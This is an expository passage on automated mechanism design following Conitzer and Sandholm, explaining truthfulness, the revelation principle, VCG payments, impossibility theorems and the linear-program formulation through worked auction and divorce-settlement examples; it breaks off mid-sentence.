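# Automated mechanism design from a formal specification: Conitzer and Sandholm's method and its limits

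## Mechanisms, truthful reporting and impossibility theorems

Mechanism design is the part of economics and computer science that deals with writing rules for people who want different things and who alone know how much they want them. Examples include the rules of auctions, elections and procurement tenders, and the procedure by which an arbitrator divides a couple's property. The designer has a goal, such as a high price or the greatest total benefit, but must get the information needed to reach it from participants who may prefer to lie.

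For decades, economists designed mechanisms by hand. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University proposed giving the job to a computer, an approach called automated mechanism design. The designer formally describes one particular situation, and an optimizer returns the best rules under which nobody gains by lying. The proposal builds on about forty years of earlier theory, which Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces from William Vickrey's work on auctions in 1961 to Roger Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction of 1981. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the key notion of incentive compatibility, meaning that no participant gains by misreporting, in 1972, according to the popular background to the economics Nobel Prize (2007).

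### Selling one item to two people

Suppose the owner of a painting wants it to go to whichever of two people values it more. Ana would pay up to 70 and Ben up to 50, but the owner doesn't know either figure, so the obvious approach is to ask them.

If the owner gives the painting away free to whoever names the higher figure, Ana and Ben will both exaggerate, and their reports won't show who values it more. Charging the winner their own bid removes the reason to exaggerate but gives bidders a reason to understate. If Ana bids 70, which is what the painting is worth to her, and wins, she gains nothing. She would rather bid 51, just above Ben, but she doesn't know what he will bid, so she has to guess. If she bids 45, the painting goes to Ben, who values it less. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* describes both failures before presenting Vickrey's solution,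 in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Under Vickrey's rule, Ana wins and pays 50. Her bid determines whether she wins but doesn't affect the price she pays if she does. If Ben bids below 70, Ana's honest bid wins. Any other winning bid would cost her the same, and a losing bid would earn her nothing. If Ben bids above 70, her honest bid loses, and she could win only by outbidding him and paying more than the painting is worth to her. Lying doesn't help her in either case, and she can work this out without knowing anything about Ben.

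### Types, truthfulness, participation and money

Ana's 70 is her *type*, the private information that determines how much each outcome is worth to her. A *type profile* lists one type for every participant, here (70, 50). A *mechanism* is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and, where the setting allows them, payments. In a *direct mechanism*, each participant only reports a type, once. Vickrey's auction is direct, but an auction in which bidders call out rising prices is not.

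Truthfulness comes in a strong and a weak form. A mechanism is truthful in *dominant strategies* if honesty is best whatever the others report, as in Vickrey's auction. In symbols, write $\theta_i$ for participant $i$'s true type, $\hat\theta_i$ for a false one and $\theta_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports. Let $o$ be the outcome the mechanism picks, $u_i$ the value participant $i$ places on it and $\pi_i$ the payment. The requirement is that, for every participant and every choice of these types,

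$$u_i(\theta_i, o(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})) - \pi_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(\theta_i, o(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i})) - \pi_i(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i}).$$

The weak form is truthfulness in *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*. It requires the same inequality to hold only on average over the others' types, assuming the others are honest. Suppose Ana and Ben each regard the other's value as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The higher report wins the painting, but each pays $r^2/200$ for a report of $r$, win or lose. If Ana reports $r$, she wins with probability $r/100$ and expects to gain $70r/100 - r^2/200$, which is greatest at $r = 70$. Honesty is therefore her best policy as long as she doesn't know Ben's report. If she found out that Ben had reported 50, she would report 51 and pay about 13 instead of 24.5.

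The same example shows the difference between two versions of *individual rationality*, the requirement that no participant does worse by taking part. The *ex post* version requires this in every case, and the rule fails it because Ben reports 50, pays 12.5 and doesn't get the painting. The *ex interim* version requires it only on average, given the participant's own type. The rule meets this version because, before the reports are in, Ben has an even chance of getting a painting worth 50 to him, an expected value of 25, and pays 12.5. Vickrey's auction satisfies both versions, since losers pay nothing and an honest winner never pays more than their value.

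*Budget balance* means that the mechanism needs no outside subsidy. Vickrey's auction takes in 50 and pays out nothing, so it meets this condition. The strict form requires the payments to sum to zero, as when one heir keeps the house and pays the other for it.

A designer might choose the weak forms because they exclude fewer mechanisms, so the best remaining mechanism may be better. However, the weak forms are less robust. Bayes-Nash truthfulness can fail if the other participants behave irrationally or if anyone has the wrong probabilities, whereas Conitzer and Sandholm point out that dominant-strategy truthfulness holds in both cases.

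### The revelation principle

Vickrey's auction is direct and truthful. By the *revelation principle*, whatever outcomes a mechanism produces when its participants play strategically, some truthful direct mechanism produces the same ones. A designer therefore cannot do better than the best truthful direct mechanism by using several rounds or by allowing for predictable lies.

In the earlier auction where the winner pays their own bid, with values equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, each bidder bids half their value in equilibrium. Suppose bidders now use an interface to take part. Ana tells the interface what the painting is worth to her, and it bids half that figure on her behalf. If her value is 70 and she reports it truthfully, the interface bids 35, just as she would have. If she reports 60 instead, it bids 30, which she could have bid without the interface but had no reason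 to. Reporting truthfully to the interface is therefore optimal, and the painting sells at the same price as before. Conitzer, in *Mechanism Design*, a chapter of his 2006 dissertation, compares the interface to the proxy agents that bid for users on eBay.

In general, let $s_i$ be participant $i$'s equilibrium strategy in the old mechanism, that is, the action they take for each type they might have, and let $g$ be the old rule from actions to outcomes. The new mechanism is

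$$o(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n) = g(s_1(\theta_1),\dots,s_n(\theta_n)).$$

If agent $i$ reports $\hat\theta_i$ instead of its true type $\theta_i$, the interface plays $s_i(\hat\theta_i)$ instead of $s_i(\theta_i)$, which was already a best choice. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy in the new mechanism if the original strategies were dominant, and a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if they formed one.

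The revelation principle guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists but, as Novikov notes, not that it is the only one. If participants randomized their strategies in the original mechanism, the new one may have to choose its outcome by lottery. The argument also assumes that participants play their best strategy without error or effort, which is open to practical objections.

Restricting the search to truthful direct mechanisms still helps a computer a great deal. The set of all possible procedures has no obvious boundary, and it is hard to see how to search it. With finitely many types, a direct mechanism is a table with one entry per type profile, so two participants with ten possible types each give a hundred entries. Truthfulness is then a finite list of inequalities that the entries must satisfy.

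### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

Vickrey's idea extends well beyond auctions. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves generalized it in the early 1970s to any choice among outcomes, provided that participants can pay. Suppose that Ana, Ben and a third neighbour, Cleo, must decide whether to build a pool or a garden on shared land, and that these are their true values:

| | Pool | Garden |
|---|---|---|
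| Ana | 60 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 50 |
| Cleo | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 65 |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, here the pool. It then charges each participant for the loss in value their presence causes the others. Without Ana, the mechanism would have picked the garden, which is worth 65 to Ben and Cleo together. The pool is worth 10 to them, so Ana pays 55. The mechanism would still pick the pool if Ben alone or Cleo alone were absent, so neither of them pays anything.

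Ben would like the garden and can get it by claiming that it is worth 60 to him. His claim would then change the decision, so he would have to pay the 55 that Ana and Cleo lose between them (70 for the pool minus 15 for the garden), but he values the garden at only 50. Cleo can also change the decision, by claiming that the garden is worth 25 to her. She would then pay 10 and be left with 5, whereas if she reported honestly she would get a pool worth 10 to her and pay nothing.

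These are not lucky numbers. If the mechanism chooses outcome $a$, participant $i$ pays

$$\pi_i = \max_b \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(a),$$

where $v_j(b)$ is the value that participant $j$ reports for outcome $b$. The first term does not depend on what $i$ reports. What remains for $i$ to maximize is their own true value for $a$ plus everybody else's reported value for $a$, and the mechanism maximizes exactly that sum if $i$ is honest. Vickrey's auction is the special case in which the outcomes are the possible winners: Ana's presence costs Ben a painting worth 50 to him, and 50 is what she pays.

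Ana's payment of 55 has to leave the group, because returning it in ways that depend on people's reports would spoil their incentives to tell the truth. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that, in general, no mechanism combines truthfulness in dominant strategies, the best outcome and payments that sum to zero. In trade, the mechanism can produce a deficit instead. Nisan applies it to one buyer and one seller. If the seller values an item at 30 and the buyer at 80, the buyer pays 30 and the seller receives 80, so somebody has to cover the difference of 50. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under mild conditions, even a mechanism that is truthful only in the Bayes-Nash sense cannot guarantee efficient trade without a subsidy or unwilling participants.

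Everything above also assumes *quasilinear* utility: a participant's satisfaction is the value of the outcome minus the payment, $v_i(o) - \pi_i$. In *Automated Mechanism Design*, another chapter of the dissertation, Conitzer splits this assumption into three restrictions: how much participants value an outcome does not depend on how much money they have, they do not care what others pay, and they are indifferent between a sure 50 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. A bidder who values a house at 500,000 but can borrow only 300,000 does not satisfy the assumption. Nisan calls the assumption that money with these properties exists "a fairly reasonable one in many circumstances", while Conitzer and Sandholm call quasilinearity "quite unrealistic". These judgments conflict less than they seem to, since a firm bidding for one contract among hundreds comes close to satisfying the assumption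 and a divorcing couple does not. In many votes, payments are out of the question whatever the participants' utilities are.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Truthful reporting is much harder to achieve without payments. Majority vote is truthful with two candidates, but with three, a voter who ranks A over B over C and knows that A has no chance does better to vote for B. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that a deterministic rule for choosing among three or more outcomes is truthful in dominant strategies only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed participant always gets their favourite. The theorem assumes that each outcome wins for some combination of reports and that participants may hold any preferences.

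Every condition of the theorem matters. For example, a rule that ignores candidate C and takes a majority vote between A and B is truthful and not a dictatorship, but the theorem does not apply to it because C can never win. Allowing lotteries helps a little. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) extended the analysis to rules that use chance and showed that the truthful ones are lotteries over two kinds of rules: those in which only one voter affects the outcome, and those in which only two candidates can win. One example is drawing a ballot at random and electing its first choice.

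The most useful of the theorem's conditions to relax is that participants may hold *any* preferences. Suppose that colleagues are choosing an office temperature, and that each has an ideal and likes a temperature less the further it is from that ideal. Choosing the median of the reported ideals is then truthful. With ideals of 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the office is set to 20, and the colleague who wants 23 gains nothing by claiming to want 30. This rule has far more than three possible outcomes and no dictator, but the theorem does not apply because nobody likes 18 and 23 degrees but hates 20. The theorem does not apply to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism for a similar reason. If an outcome includes what everyone pays, quasilinear participants never prefer paying more to paying less for the same decision, which rules out many conceivable preferences.

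### Linear programs and NP-complete problems

Whether a computer can find good rules depends on what kind of problem the search is, and two kinds matter for automated mechanism design.

A *linear program* is a problem of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. For example, a bakery that earns 2 on each loaf and 5 on each cake must decide how many of each to bake with limited flour and oven time. The problem is linear because doubling the number of loaves doubles the flour they use and the money they earn, and no unknown is multiplied by another. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and they routinely solve programs with very many unknowns. The guarantee on solving time does not hold in general when the unknowns must be whole numbers or yes-or-no decisions.

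An *NP-complete* problem is one whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, can take impossibly long to find. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the example of picking 100 students for a dormitory so that no two of them appear on a list of incompatible pairs. Anyone can check a proposed group against the list, but no computer would last long enough to try every possible group. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. Maths Careers explains that a fast method for one NP-complete problem could be adapted to every problem whose answers are quick to check. NP-completeness describes how the time needed for the hardest cases grows with their size, so small instances and many medium-sized ones can still be solved.

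### The 2002 proposal

By 2002, researchers had designed a small number of general mechanisms by hand, each for a whole class of settings and one objective. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism maximizes total welfare. Myerson's auction maximizes the seller's revenue, but only for a single item. Most of these mechanisms assume quasilinear utility, which involves payments, so they do not apply to settings such as barter exchanges, where payments are not allowed.

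Conitzer and Sandholm suggested designing a separate mechanism for each setting instead of a general one. The designer specifies the participants, the outcomes, each participant's possible types with their probabilities, and how much each outcome is worth to each type. The designer also specifies an objective and the form of truthfulness required. The method then produces a truthful mechanism that is optimal for that objective in that setting.

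They claimed three advantages. The method works where the assumptions behind the classical mechanisms fail. Even where those assumptions hold, it may give better results than the classical mechanisms because it uses what the designer knows about the participants. It may also get around impossibility theorems, since a mechanism for one setting only has to work for the preferences found in that setting. The dissertation adds that the method shifts the work of design from people to a machine.

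The claim of better results is close to true by construction. For the types in the specification, the optimizer's candidates include any classical mechanism that meets the requirements, so the optimum cannot score below it. The claim about impossibility theorems depends on which preferences can occur. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies only when every preference is possible, so a designer who can list the preferences that actually occur may find a good truthful rule that the theorem would otherwise forbid. If no such rule exists, the optimizer returns the least bad one. In both cases, the result depends on the list being complete. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism needs no probabilities and stays truthful for valuations its designer never considered, whereas a mechanism computed for ten listed types is not guaranteed to be truthful for an eleventh.

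Conitzer and Sandholm stress that the computer has to solve the problem anew for every setting, which is a drawback of their method. They proved that in settings without payments, finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete even with two participants. If the mechanism can choose its outcome by lottery, the problem becomes a linear program for any fixed number of participants.

Automated mechanism design differs from *algorithmic* mechanism design, a field named after Nisan and Ronen's *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001). In that field, people devise the mechanism by hand, and the computational concern is whether it runs quickly. One of Nisan and Ronen's problems is to divide tasks among machines so that the last task finishes as early as possible, when only each machine's owner knows how fast it is. Their mechanism gives each task to the machine whose owner reports the shortest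 time for it and pays that owner the second-shortest time reported. It is truthful and quick to compute, and with $n$ machines the finishing time is at most $n$ times the best possible. In automated mechanism design, the heavy computation happens before any participant reports anything. Once the optimizer has filled in the table, running the mechanism means looking up one entry and, if that entry is a lottery, drawing from it.

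## What the specification contains and what it leaves out

Before an optimizer can search for the best mechanism, the designer has to write the whole problem down. Conitzer's chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* defines a setting by five ingredients:

- a finite set $O$ of outcomes
- a finite set of participants, numbered 1 to $n$
- a finite set $\Theta_i$ of possible types for each participant
- a *prior*, which gives the probability of each type (or of each type profile, if one participant's type carries information about another's)
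- a utility function $u_i(\theta_i, o)$ for each participant, which gives the worth of outcome $o$ to type $\theta_i$

The designer adds an objective, whose expected value the mechanism should maximize. The designer also chooses whether truthfulness must hold in dominant strategies or only in Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and whether individual rationality must hold ex post, ex interim or not at all. The last two choices are whether to allow payments and whether to allow lotteries.

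Sandholm's 2003 overview, also titled *Automated Mechanism Design*, assumes that everybody knows every participant's utility function, but only the participant knows their own type.

A *benevolent* designer has an objective that depends on how well the participants do. It may be social welfare, the sum of their utilities, or it may be the utility of whoever does worst. A *self-interested* designer maximizes

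$$g(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i,$$

where $g(o)$ is the designer's own value for the outcome and $\pi_i$ is participant $i$'s payment. A seller who only wants money has $g = 0$ for every outcome. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Automated Mechanism Design for a Self-Interested Designer*, explain why such a designer needs to ask about preferences at all: participants can stay away. Without an individual rationality constraint, the designer would pick a favourite outcome and charge everyone an unlimited amount. With one, the specification must also include a fallback, the outcome for someone who doesn't take part, which by convention is worth 0 to every type.

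### A divorce settlement

Conitzer's chapter illustrates all this with a divorcing couple who own a painting. An arbitrator can give it to the husband, give it to the wife, hang it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse independently has a high type with probability 0.2 and a low type with probability 0.8. The utilities are the same for both:

| Outcome | Low type | High type |
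|---|---|---|
| Gets the painting | 2 | 100 |
| Other spouse gets it | 0 | 0 |
| Museum | 1 | 50 |
| Burning | −10 | −10 |

A benevolent arbitrator wants to maximize expected welfare, counting payments as losses. There are four type profiles and four outcomes, so without payments or lotteries there are only 4⁴ = 256 possible rules. The next table shows the chapter's optimal rules as the switches change, with the expected welfare calculated from the probabilities and utilities above. The last row shows the expected welfare an arbitrator could achieve if they knew the types.

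| Requirements | Both low | Only wife high | Only husband high | Both high | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategies | Husband | Husband | Husband | Husband | 21.60 |
| Bayes-Nash | Museum | Wife | Husband | Burn | 32.48 |
| Bayes-Nash with lotteries | Husband 57%, wife 43% | Wife | Husband | Husband 55%, burn 45% | 35.10 |
| Dominant strategies with payments | Husband | Wife, who pays 2 | Husband | Wife, who pays 2 | 36.88 |
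| Types known | Any but burning | Wife | Husband | Any but burning | 37.28 |

The arbitrator has a problem because a spouse with the low type also wants the painting and loses nothing by claiming to have the high type. If truthful reporting must be a dominant strategy, the best rule ignores the reports and yields an expected value of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 21.6.

Burning the painting becomes useful if the requirement is relaxed to Bayes-Nash truthfulness. Suppose the wife's type is low. If she reports this truthfully, there is a 0.8 chance that the painting goes to the museum, which is worth 1 to her, and otherwise she gets nothing, so her expected utility is 0.8. If she claims to be high, she has a 0.8 chance of getting the painting, which is worth 2 to her, and a 0.2 chance that the husband also reports high and the painting burns, which is worth −10. Her expected utility is then 0.8 × 2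 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so she does better to report truthfully. If her type is high, the painting is worth 100 to her, and the risk of burning is worth taking.

All of the improvement comes from including burning in the list of outcomes. Without it, both types would want the largest possible expected share of the painting, with the museum counting as half. A truthful rule would then have to give a spouse the same expected share for either report, and welfare would be 21.6 under every such rule, with or without lotteries. An arbitrator who left burning off the list because it seemed absurd would not discover the improvement.

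Lotteries help because burning the painting with certainty is a harsher threat than necessary. Let $q$ be the probability of burning when both report high, with the husband getting the painting otherwise. Two honest low spouses expect a total of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The payoffs each could expect from lying while the other stays honest total 3.6 − 4.4$q$. Honesty requires this second total to be no more than the first, so $q \ge 5/11$, or about 45%. The husband has more to gain from lying because he may get the painting when both report high, so the split when both report low is uneven to compensate him.

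With payments, the wife can buy the painting for 2. That price is just high enough to stop a low wife from claiming to be high, and the painting always goes to someone who values it most. The couple loses 2 whenever the wife is high, or 0.4 on average. Conitzer's lecture slides, also titled *Automated Mechanism Design*, use the same example with rescaled utilities, and their totals match those of the last three optimized rules in the table. The slides also give a total for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which corresponds to 31.36 here. That is less than the couple gets from the rule that sometimes burns their painting, because when both spouses are high, they lose the painting's entire value in payments.

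The published payment rule is optimal only if spouses can pay money but not receive it, a restriction the chapter doesn't state explicitly. If the arbitrator passed the wife's payment of 2 to the husband, welfare would reach 37.28, the same as with known types. Both spouses would still report honestly, since the husband's report affects nothing.

The burning rules also work only if the arbitrator is willing to burn the painting. When both spouses report high, all three people would prefer any other outcome. If the spouses expect the arbitrator to relent, low spouses will report high. Mechanism design normally assumes that the designer can commit to the rules in advance, and the specification includes no check that this is true.

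If the arbitrator is greedy and keeps the payments, the specification needs a participation constraint. With ex post individual rationality and dominant strategies, the optimal rule sells the painting for 100 to a spouse who reports high. If both report low, the arbitrator burns it and pays each of them 10 in compensation. The arbitrator's expected revenue is 0.36 × 100 − 0.64 × 20 = 23.2. Selling the husband the painting for 2 when both report low would reduce this to 21.6, because a husband who values it highly would then also report low and pay 2.

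The slides set the fallback at the value of burning the painting rather than that of losing it to the other spouse. Each spouse will then pay 10 more to avoid the fallback, and the arbitrator's expected income rises from 23.2 to 43.2 in the chapter's units. Both a self-interested designer and the participants therefore have good reason to be careful about what happens if people walk away.

### Fairness and other properties nobody specified

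Conitzer remarks that the solver doesn't look for the fairest mechanism because fairness is not in the objective. It can therefore return the rule that always gives the painting to the husband, even though always choosing the museum is fairer, just as truthful and also yields 21.6. Maximizing the utility of the worse-off spouse would favor the museum, which scores 2.96 on that objective, over the husband rule, which scores 0. The lottery rule also has a fair version that is equally good. It chooses the museum when both spouses are low types and gives each an equal chance of getting the painting when both are high types.

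Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer (2003), in *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms*, ran into the same issue when they applied the method to ratings. In one of their examples, three conference reviewers rate a paper from 1 to 5. Two give it a 4 and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If she rates it 3, the average rounds to 4, but she can bring the result down to 3 by rating it 1. Jameson and his colleagues used the optimizer to look for rules that are truthful in dominant strategies, for two or three raters and four to seven possible ratings.

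One of the resulting rules gave a paper a score of 4 when the first rater said 4 and the second said 5, but a score of 5 when the raters swapped ratings. The researchers doubted that any conference chair would adopt this rule, and discussed five properties a designer might want.

Symmetry is easy to require and reduces the number of unknowns, and in the reported tests it did not make the results worse. Determinism matters if raters can change their ratings after a draw, because someone unhappy with the result could make a small change in the hope of a better draw. Equity can be included in the objective. With two raters, seven possible ratings and dissatisfaction proportional to distance, adding it reduced the average gap between the two raters' dissatisfaction from 1.49 to 0.88, with almost no loss in total utility. Familiarity, meaning that people can understand and apply the rule, was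 the hardest to specify. For one kind of utility function, the optimizer returned probabilities such as 0.9594 and 0.2202 for a rule that performed no better than flipping a coin between the two ratings. The fifth property, robustness to a wrong utility function, is a more general problem for the method.

Jameson and colleagues also compared the computed rules with plain averaging when the last rater sees the other ratings and manipulates. For three raters and five possible ratings, manipulated averaging matched or slightly beat the rules optimized for utility and equity together. The differences were tiny, and only one rater manipulated, so this is weak evidence for averaging. Still, it shows that requiring truthfulness can harm the outcome as much as the manipulation it prevents. This doesn't contradict the revelation principle, which compares truthful mechanisms with the equilibrium of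 a manipulable one, because it is not an equilibrium for one rater to manipulate while the others stay honest.

### Where the prior comes from

The most common objection to this kind of design is that it requires a prior, but how much this matters depends on the solution concept. Albert, Conitzer and Stone (2017), in *Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms*, call a mechanism *weakly* prior-dependent if the prior affects only its objective, as happens with dominant strategies and ex post individual rationality. A wrong prior then gives a worse mechanism than necessary, but people still report honestly and take part. A mechanism with only the Bayes-Nash and ex interim guarantees is *strongly* prior-dependent, and both guarantees can fail if the prior is wrong.

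In the divorce example, a small error about one spouse's beliefs is enough to undermine the lottery rule. A low wife is indifferent between honesty and lying if she thinks the husband is low with probability 0.8. If she thinks the probability is 0.81, she does better by always claiming to be high. If the true probability is still 0.8, expected welfare drops from 35.1 to 26.4, even though the husband's best response is to stay honest. The rule has no margin for error because the optimizer has reduced the burning probability to the lowest value that works. The cruder rule, which always burns the painting when both report high, keeps both spouses honest as long as each thinks the other is low with a probability between 1/6 and 10/11.

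A designer can restore the margin deliberately. Albert and colleagues replace the single prior with a set of distributions certain to contain the true one, and require truthfulness and participation under every distribution in it. In the divorce example, burning with probability 61% instead of 45%, and adjusting the split when both report low, keeps both spouses honest for beliefs anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85. Welfare falls only from 35.1 to 34.4. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) proves a similar result for its own class of mechanisms, where the loss from a small safety margin is roughly proportional to the margin's size. If the designer knows nothing about the distribution, the optimal robust mechanism of Albert and colleagues reduces to the optimal ex post one.

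The best defence of priors is that they help most where other tools are weakest. A seller with many bidders can rely on competition, but Albert and colleagues cite a US government report on 19,688 procurement auctions held in 2012, more than a third of which had a single bidder. With so little competition, the price depends on what the buyer knows about the supplier. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved in 1985 that if a bidder's value is correlated with a signal the seller can check, a seller who knows the exact distribution can usually earn as much on average as if she knew the bidder's value. The result is fragile for the same reason as the lottery rule, since it uses carefully balanced bets on the signal that work only if the seller is right about the bidder's beliefs.

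Organizations that run the same kind of auction repeatedly can estimate the prior from data. Novikov describes modern automated design as a field in which the designer knows the distribution from a sample. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2016), in *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design*, calculated how many sampled valuations are needed for an auction's revenue on the sample to be close to its expected revenue on new bidders. Their bounds cover standard classes of auctions for bundles of goods. Optimizing without restricting the search to such classes is riskier. *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (2019) warns that a mechanism that does well on an estimated distribution may overfit its details and do terribly on the true one. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) points out that long-term use of a mechanism generates new information about the participants, which may no longer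 justify the prior behind it.

A designer can also do without a prior. In Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, the designer states only which types are possible and then minimizes the largest shortfall from the best outcome. The museum beats the husband by this standard, because always choosing the museum falls short by at most 49, while always choosing the husband falls short by 98 when only the wife has the high type. The drawback is that the worst case counts fully however unlikely it is.

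Some research supports choosing dominant strategies when the designer knows what people want but not what they believe about each other. Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, study a designer who judges each rule by its worst-case performance over those beliefs. They show that dominant-strategy rules are optimal for votes between two alternatives, under a regularity condition. The result does not automatically extend to problems with more outcomes.

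### Known utility functions

The designer must supply a list of possible preferences that includes each person's actual ones, but need not know which those are. A designer who isn't sure whether a reviewer minds large errors more than proportionally can list both possibilities as separate types. This works well for a bidder who wants one item and cares only about money, since a single number describes the preference. It works less well when outcomes have many features. Hyafil and Boutilier note that people may find exact utilities hard to compute or communicate, and may be uncomfortable stating them precisely. Jameson and colleagues add that the list of possible utility functions can become very long, which quickly increases the computation needed for the optimization.

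Leaving a preference off the list can be costly even if it is very close to one on the list. Suppose the greedy arbitrator charges the wife 100 for the painting if she reports high, but it is worth only 99 to her. She will report low. If the husband also reports low, the arbitrator burns the painting and pays out 20 instead of collecting 100. Charging 98 would have avoided this and given up only 2.

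Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with Misspecified Models*, found the same pattern in a much more general model of a seller who offers a menu of products. A slightly wrong model can cause large losses, and these need not vanish as the model approaches the truth, because buyers may switch from an expensive product to a very different cheap one. The paper's remedy is to compute the optimal menu and then discount each item by a fixed share of its profit. Expensive, profitable items get the largest discounts, which draws wavering buyers towards them, and the seller's loss then shrinks to zero as the model improves. The median rule that set the office temperature doesn't need this kind of correction, because it stays truthful however strongly people mind being far from their ideal.

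### Finite types for continuous values

Real valuations can usually take any value in a range, but Conitzer's method needs a finite list of types. In his chapter, he says one can approximate the continuous range with a discrete one, and he leaves better methods to future research.

A coarse approximation of the possible values can work badly. The divorce rule with payments lets the wife buy the painting for 2, which is efficient when the only possible values are 2 and 100. If the painting is worth 3 to her and 100 to her husband, she will still buy it. She isn't manipulating the rule, since none of the reports it allows matches her value, but the painting goes to the person who values it less.

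A fine grid is much safer. *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2011) analyses auctions in which the designer rounds every value down to a multiple of $\delta$ and optimizes for the rounded values, allowing bidders to gain up to $\delta$ by lying. When bidders with unrounded values use the mechanism, they gain at most $2\delta$ on average by lying, and the seller loses at most $\delta T$ in expected revenue, where $T$ is the most items the auction can award. If $\delta$ is one cent and $T$ is ten, then on average a bidder gains at most two cents by lying and the seller loses at most ten cents. A further construction makes the mechanism exactly truthful in the Bayes-Nash sense but reduces revenue slightly further.

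Discretization has a strong defence in auctions, where values are amounts of money and a small error in a value has a small effect. That defence doesn't cover settings without payments. Fine grids are also large. With values from 0 to 100 in steps of 1, a bidder has 101 possible types for one item but 10,201 for two separately valued items.

The designer can also keep the continuous range of types and check the constraints on a sample. *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) tests the participation constraint on 50 randomly drawn types. If all 50 pass, the designer can be 95% confident that at least 94% of types lose no more than a small tolerance by taking part, whereas listing the types allows a guarantee for every type on the list.

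### A fixed list of participants and outcomes

The specification also fixes who takes part, but a designer who is unsure whether a fourth bidder will turn up can include that bidder with an extra type, "absent", that values every outcome at 0. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that an additional participant can never hurt the designer, because the mechanism can always ignore that person. However, each potential participant makes the table larger, so including everyone who might take part is practical for three regular suppliers but not for an open website.

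The truthfulness constraints cover only one participant's lie at a time, and nothing else in the standard specification rules out agreements to lie. Two high spouses who face the burning rule could agree that the wife will report low. The husband would then get the painting, and both would be better off than if it burned.

The list of outcomes is also closed, so if the couple could sell the painting and split the money, the optimizer could not select that option unless the arbitrator had listed it. In a court or an auction house, the possible outcomes are often few and well known, so it is reasonable to assume that the list is complete. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) considers a much harder case, networks of AI agents that take on open-ended tasks and look for loopholes in the rules. It criticizes existing automated mechanism design for mostly assuming explicit utilities,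 finitely many actions and a fairly static environment. It proposes having language models revise rules written in ordinary language. That approach can be applied to problems nobody can list in advance, but without a list there is no finite set of inequalities with which to prove that honesty is optimal.

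## How the mechanism is computed and what is proved about it

Because the specification lists finitely many types, the requirement that no agent can gain by misreporting its type is a finite list of inequalities. If the mechanism may use lotteries, these inequalities are linear, and the best mechanism can be found by solving one linear program.

### The linear program

The unknowns are the entries of the table that defines the mechanism. For every type profile $\theta = (\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$ and every outcome $o$, there is one unknown $p(o\mid\theta)$, the probability that the mechanism chooses $o$ when the participants report $\theta$. If the setting allows payments, there is also an unknown $\pi_i(\theta)$ for each participant $i$, the amount that $i$ pays at that profile. The utilities and the prior are constants supplied by the designer.

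At every profile, the probabilities must form a lottery:

$$p(o\mid\theta) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } o, \qquad \sum_{o} p(o\mid\theta) = 1.$$

The mechanism doesn't need a separate lottery for payments if the designer and the participants are risk neutral about money. Sandholm explains in his overview that only the average payment then matters to them, so one payment amount for each participant and profile is enough.

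All the other constraints use the same quantity, the payoff a participant can expect from a given report. Suppose participant $i$ has the true type $\theta_i$ and reports $\hat\theta_i$, while the others report $\theta_{-i}$. The expected payoff is

$$U_i(\hat\theta_i;\,\theta_i,\theta_{-i}) \;=\; \sum_{o} p(o\mid\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\,u_i(\theta_i,o) \;-\; \pi_i(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i}).$$

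The report determines which entry of the table applies, and the true type determines what that entry is worth.

For truthfulness in dominant strategies, the program needs one inequality for every participant, every profile and every false report:

$$U_i(\theta_i;\,\theta_i,\theta_{-i}) \;\ge\; U_i(\hat\theta_i;\,\theta_i,\theta_{-i}).$$

In words, whatever the others report, honesty earns at least as much as the lie. For Bayes-Nash truthfulness, the same comparison only has to hold on average. Let $\gamma(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)$ be the probability of the others' types given that $i$ has type $\theta_i$. For every participant, true type and false report,

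$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} \gamma(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,U_i(\theta_i;\,\theta_i,\theta_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{\theta_{-i}} \gamma(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,U_i(\hat\theta_i;\,\theta_i,\theta_{-i}).$$

The weights are the same on both sides because lying changes a participant's report but not what they believe about the others.

The two forms of individual rationality compare the honest payoff with the fallback, which is worth 0. The ex post form requires, at every profile,

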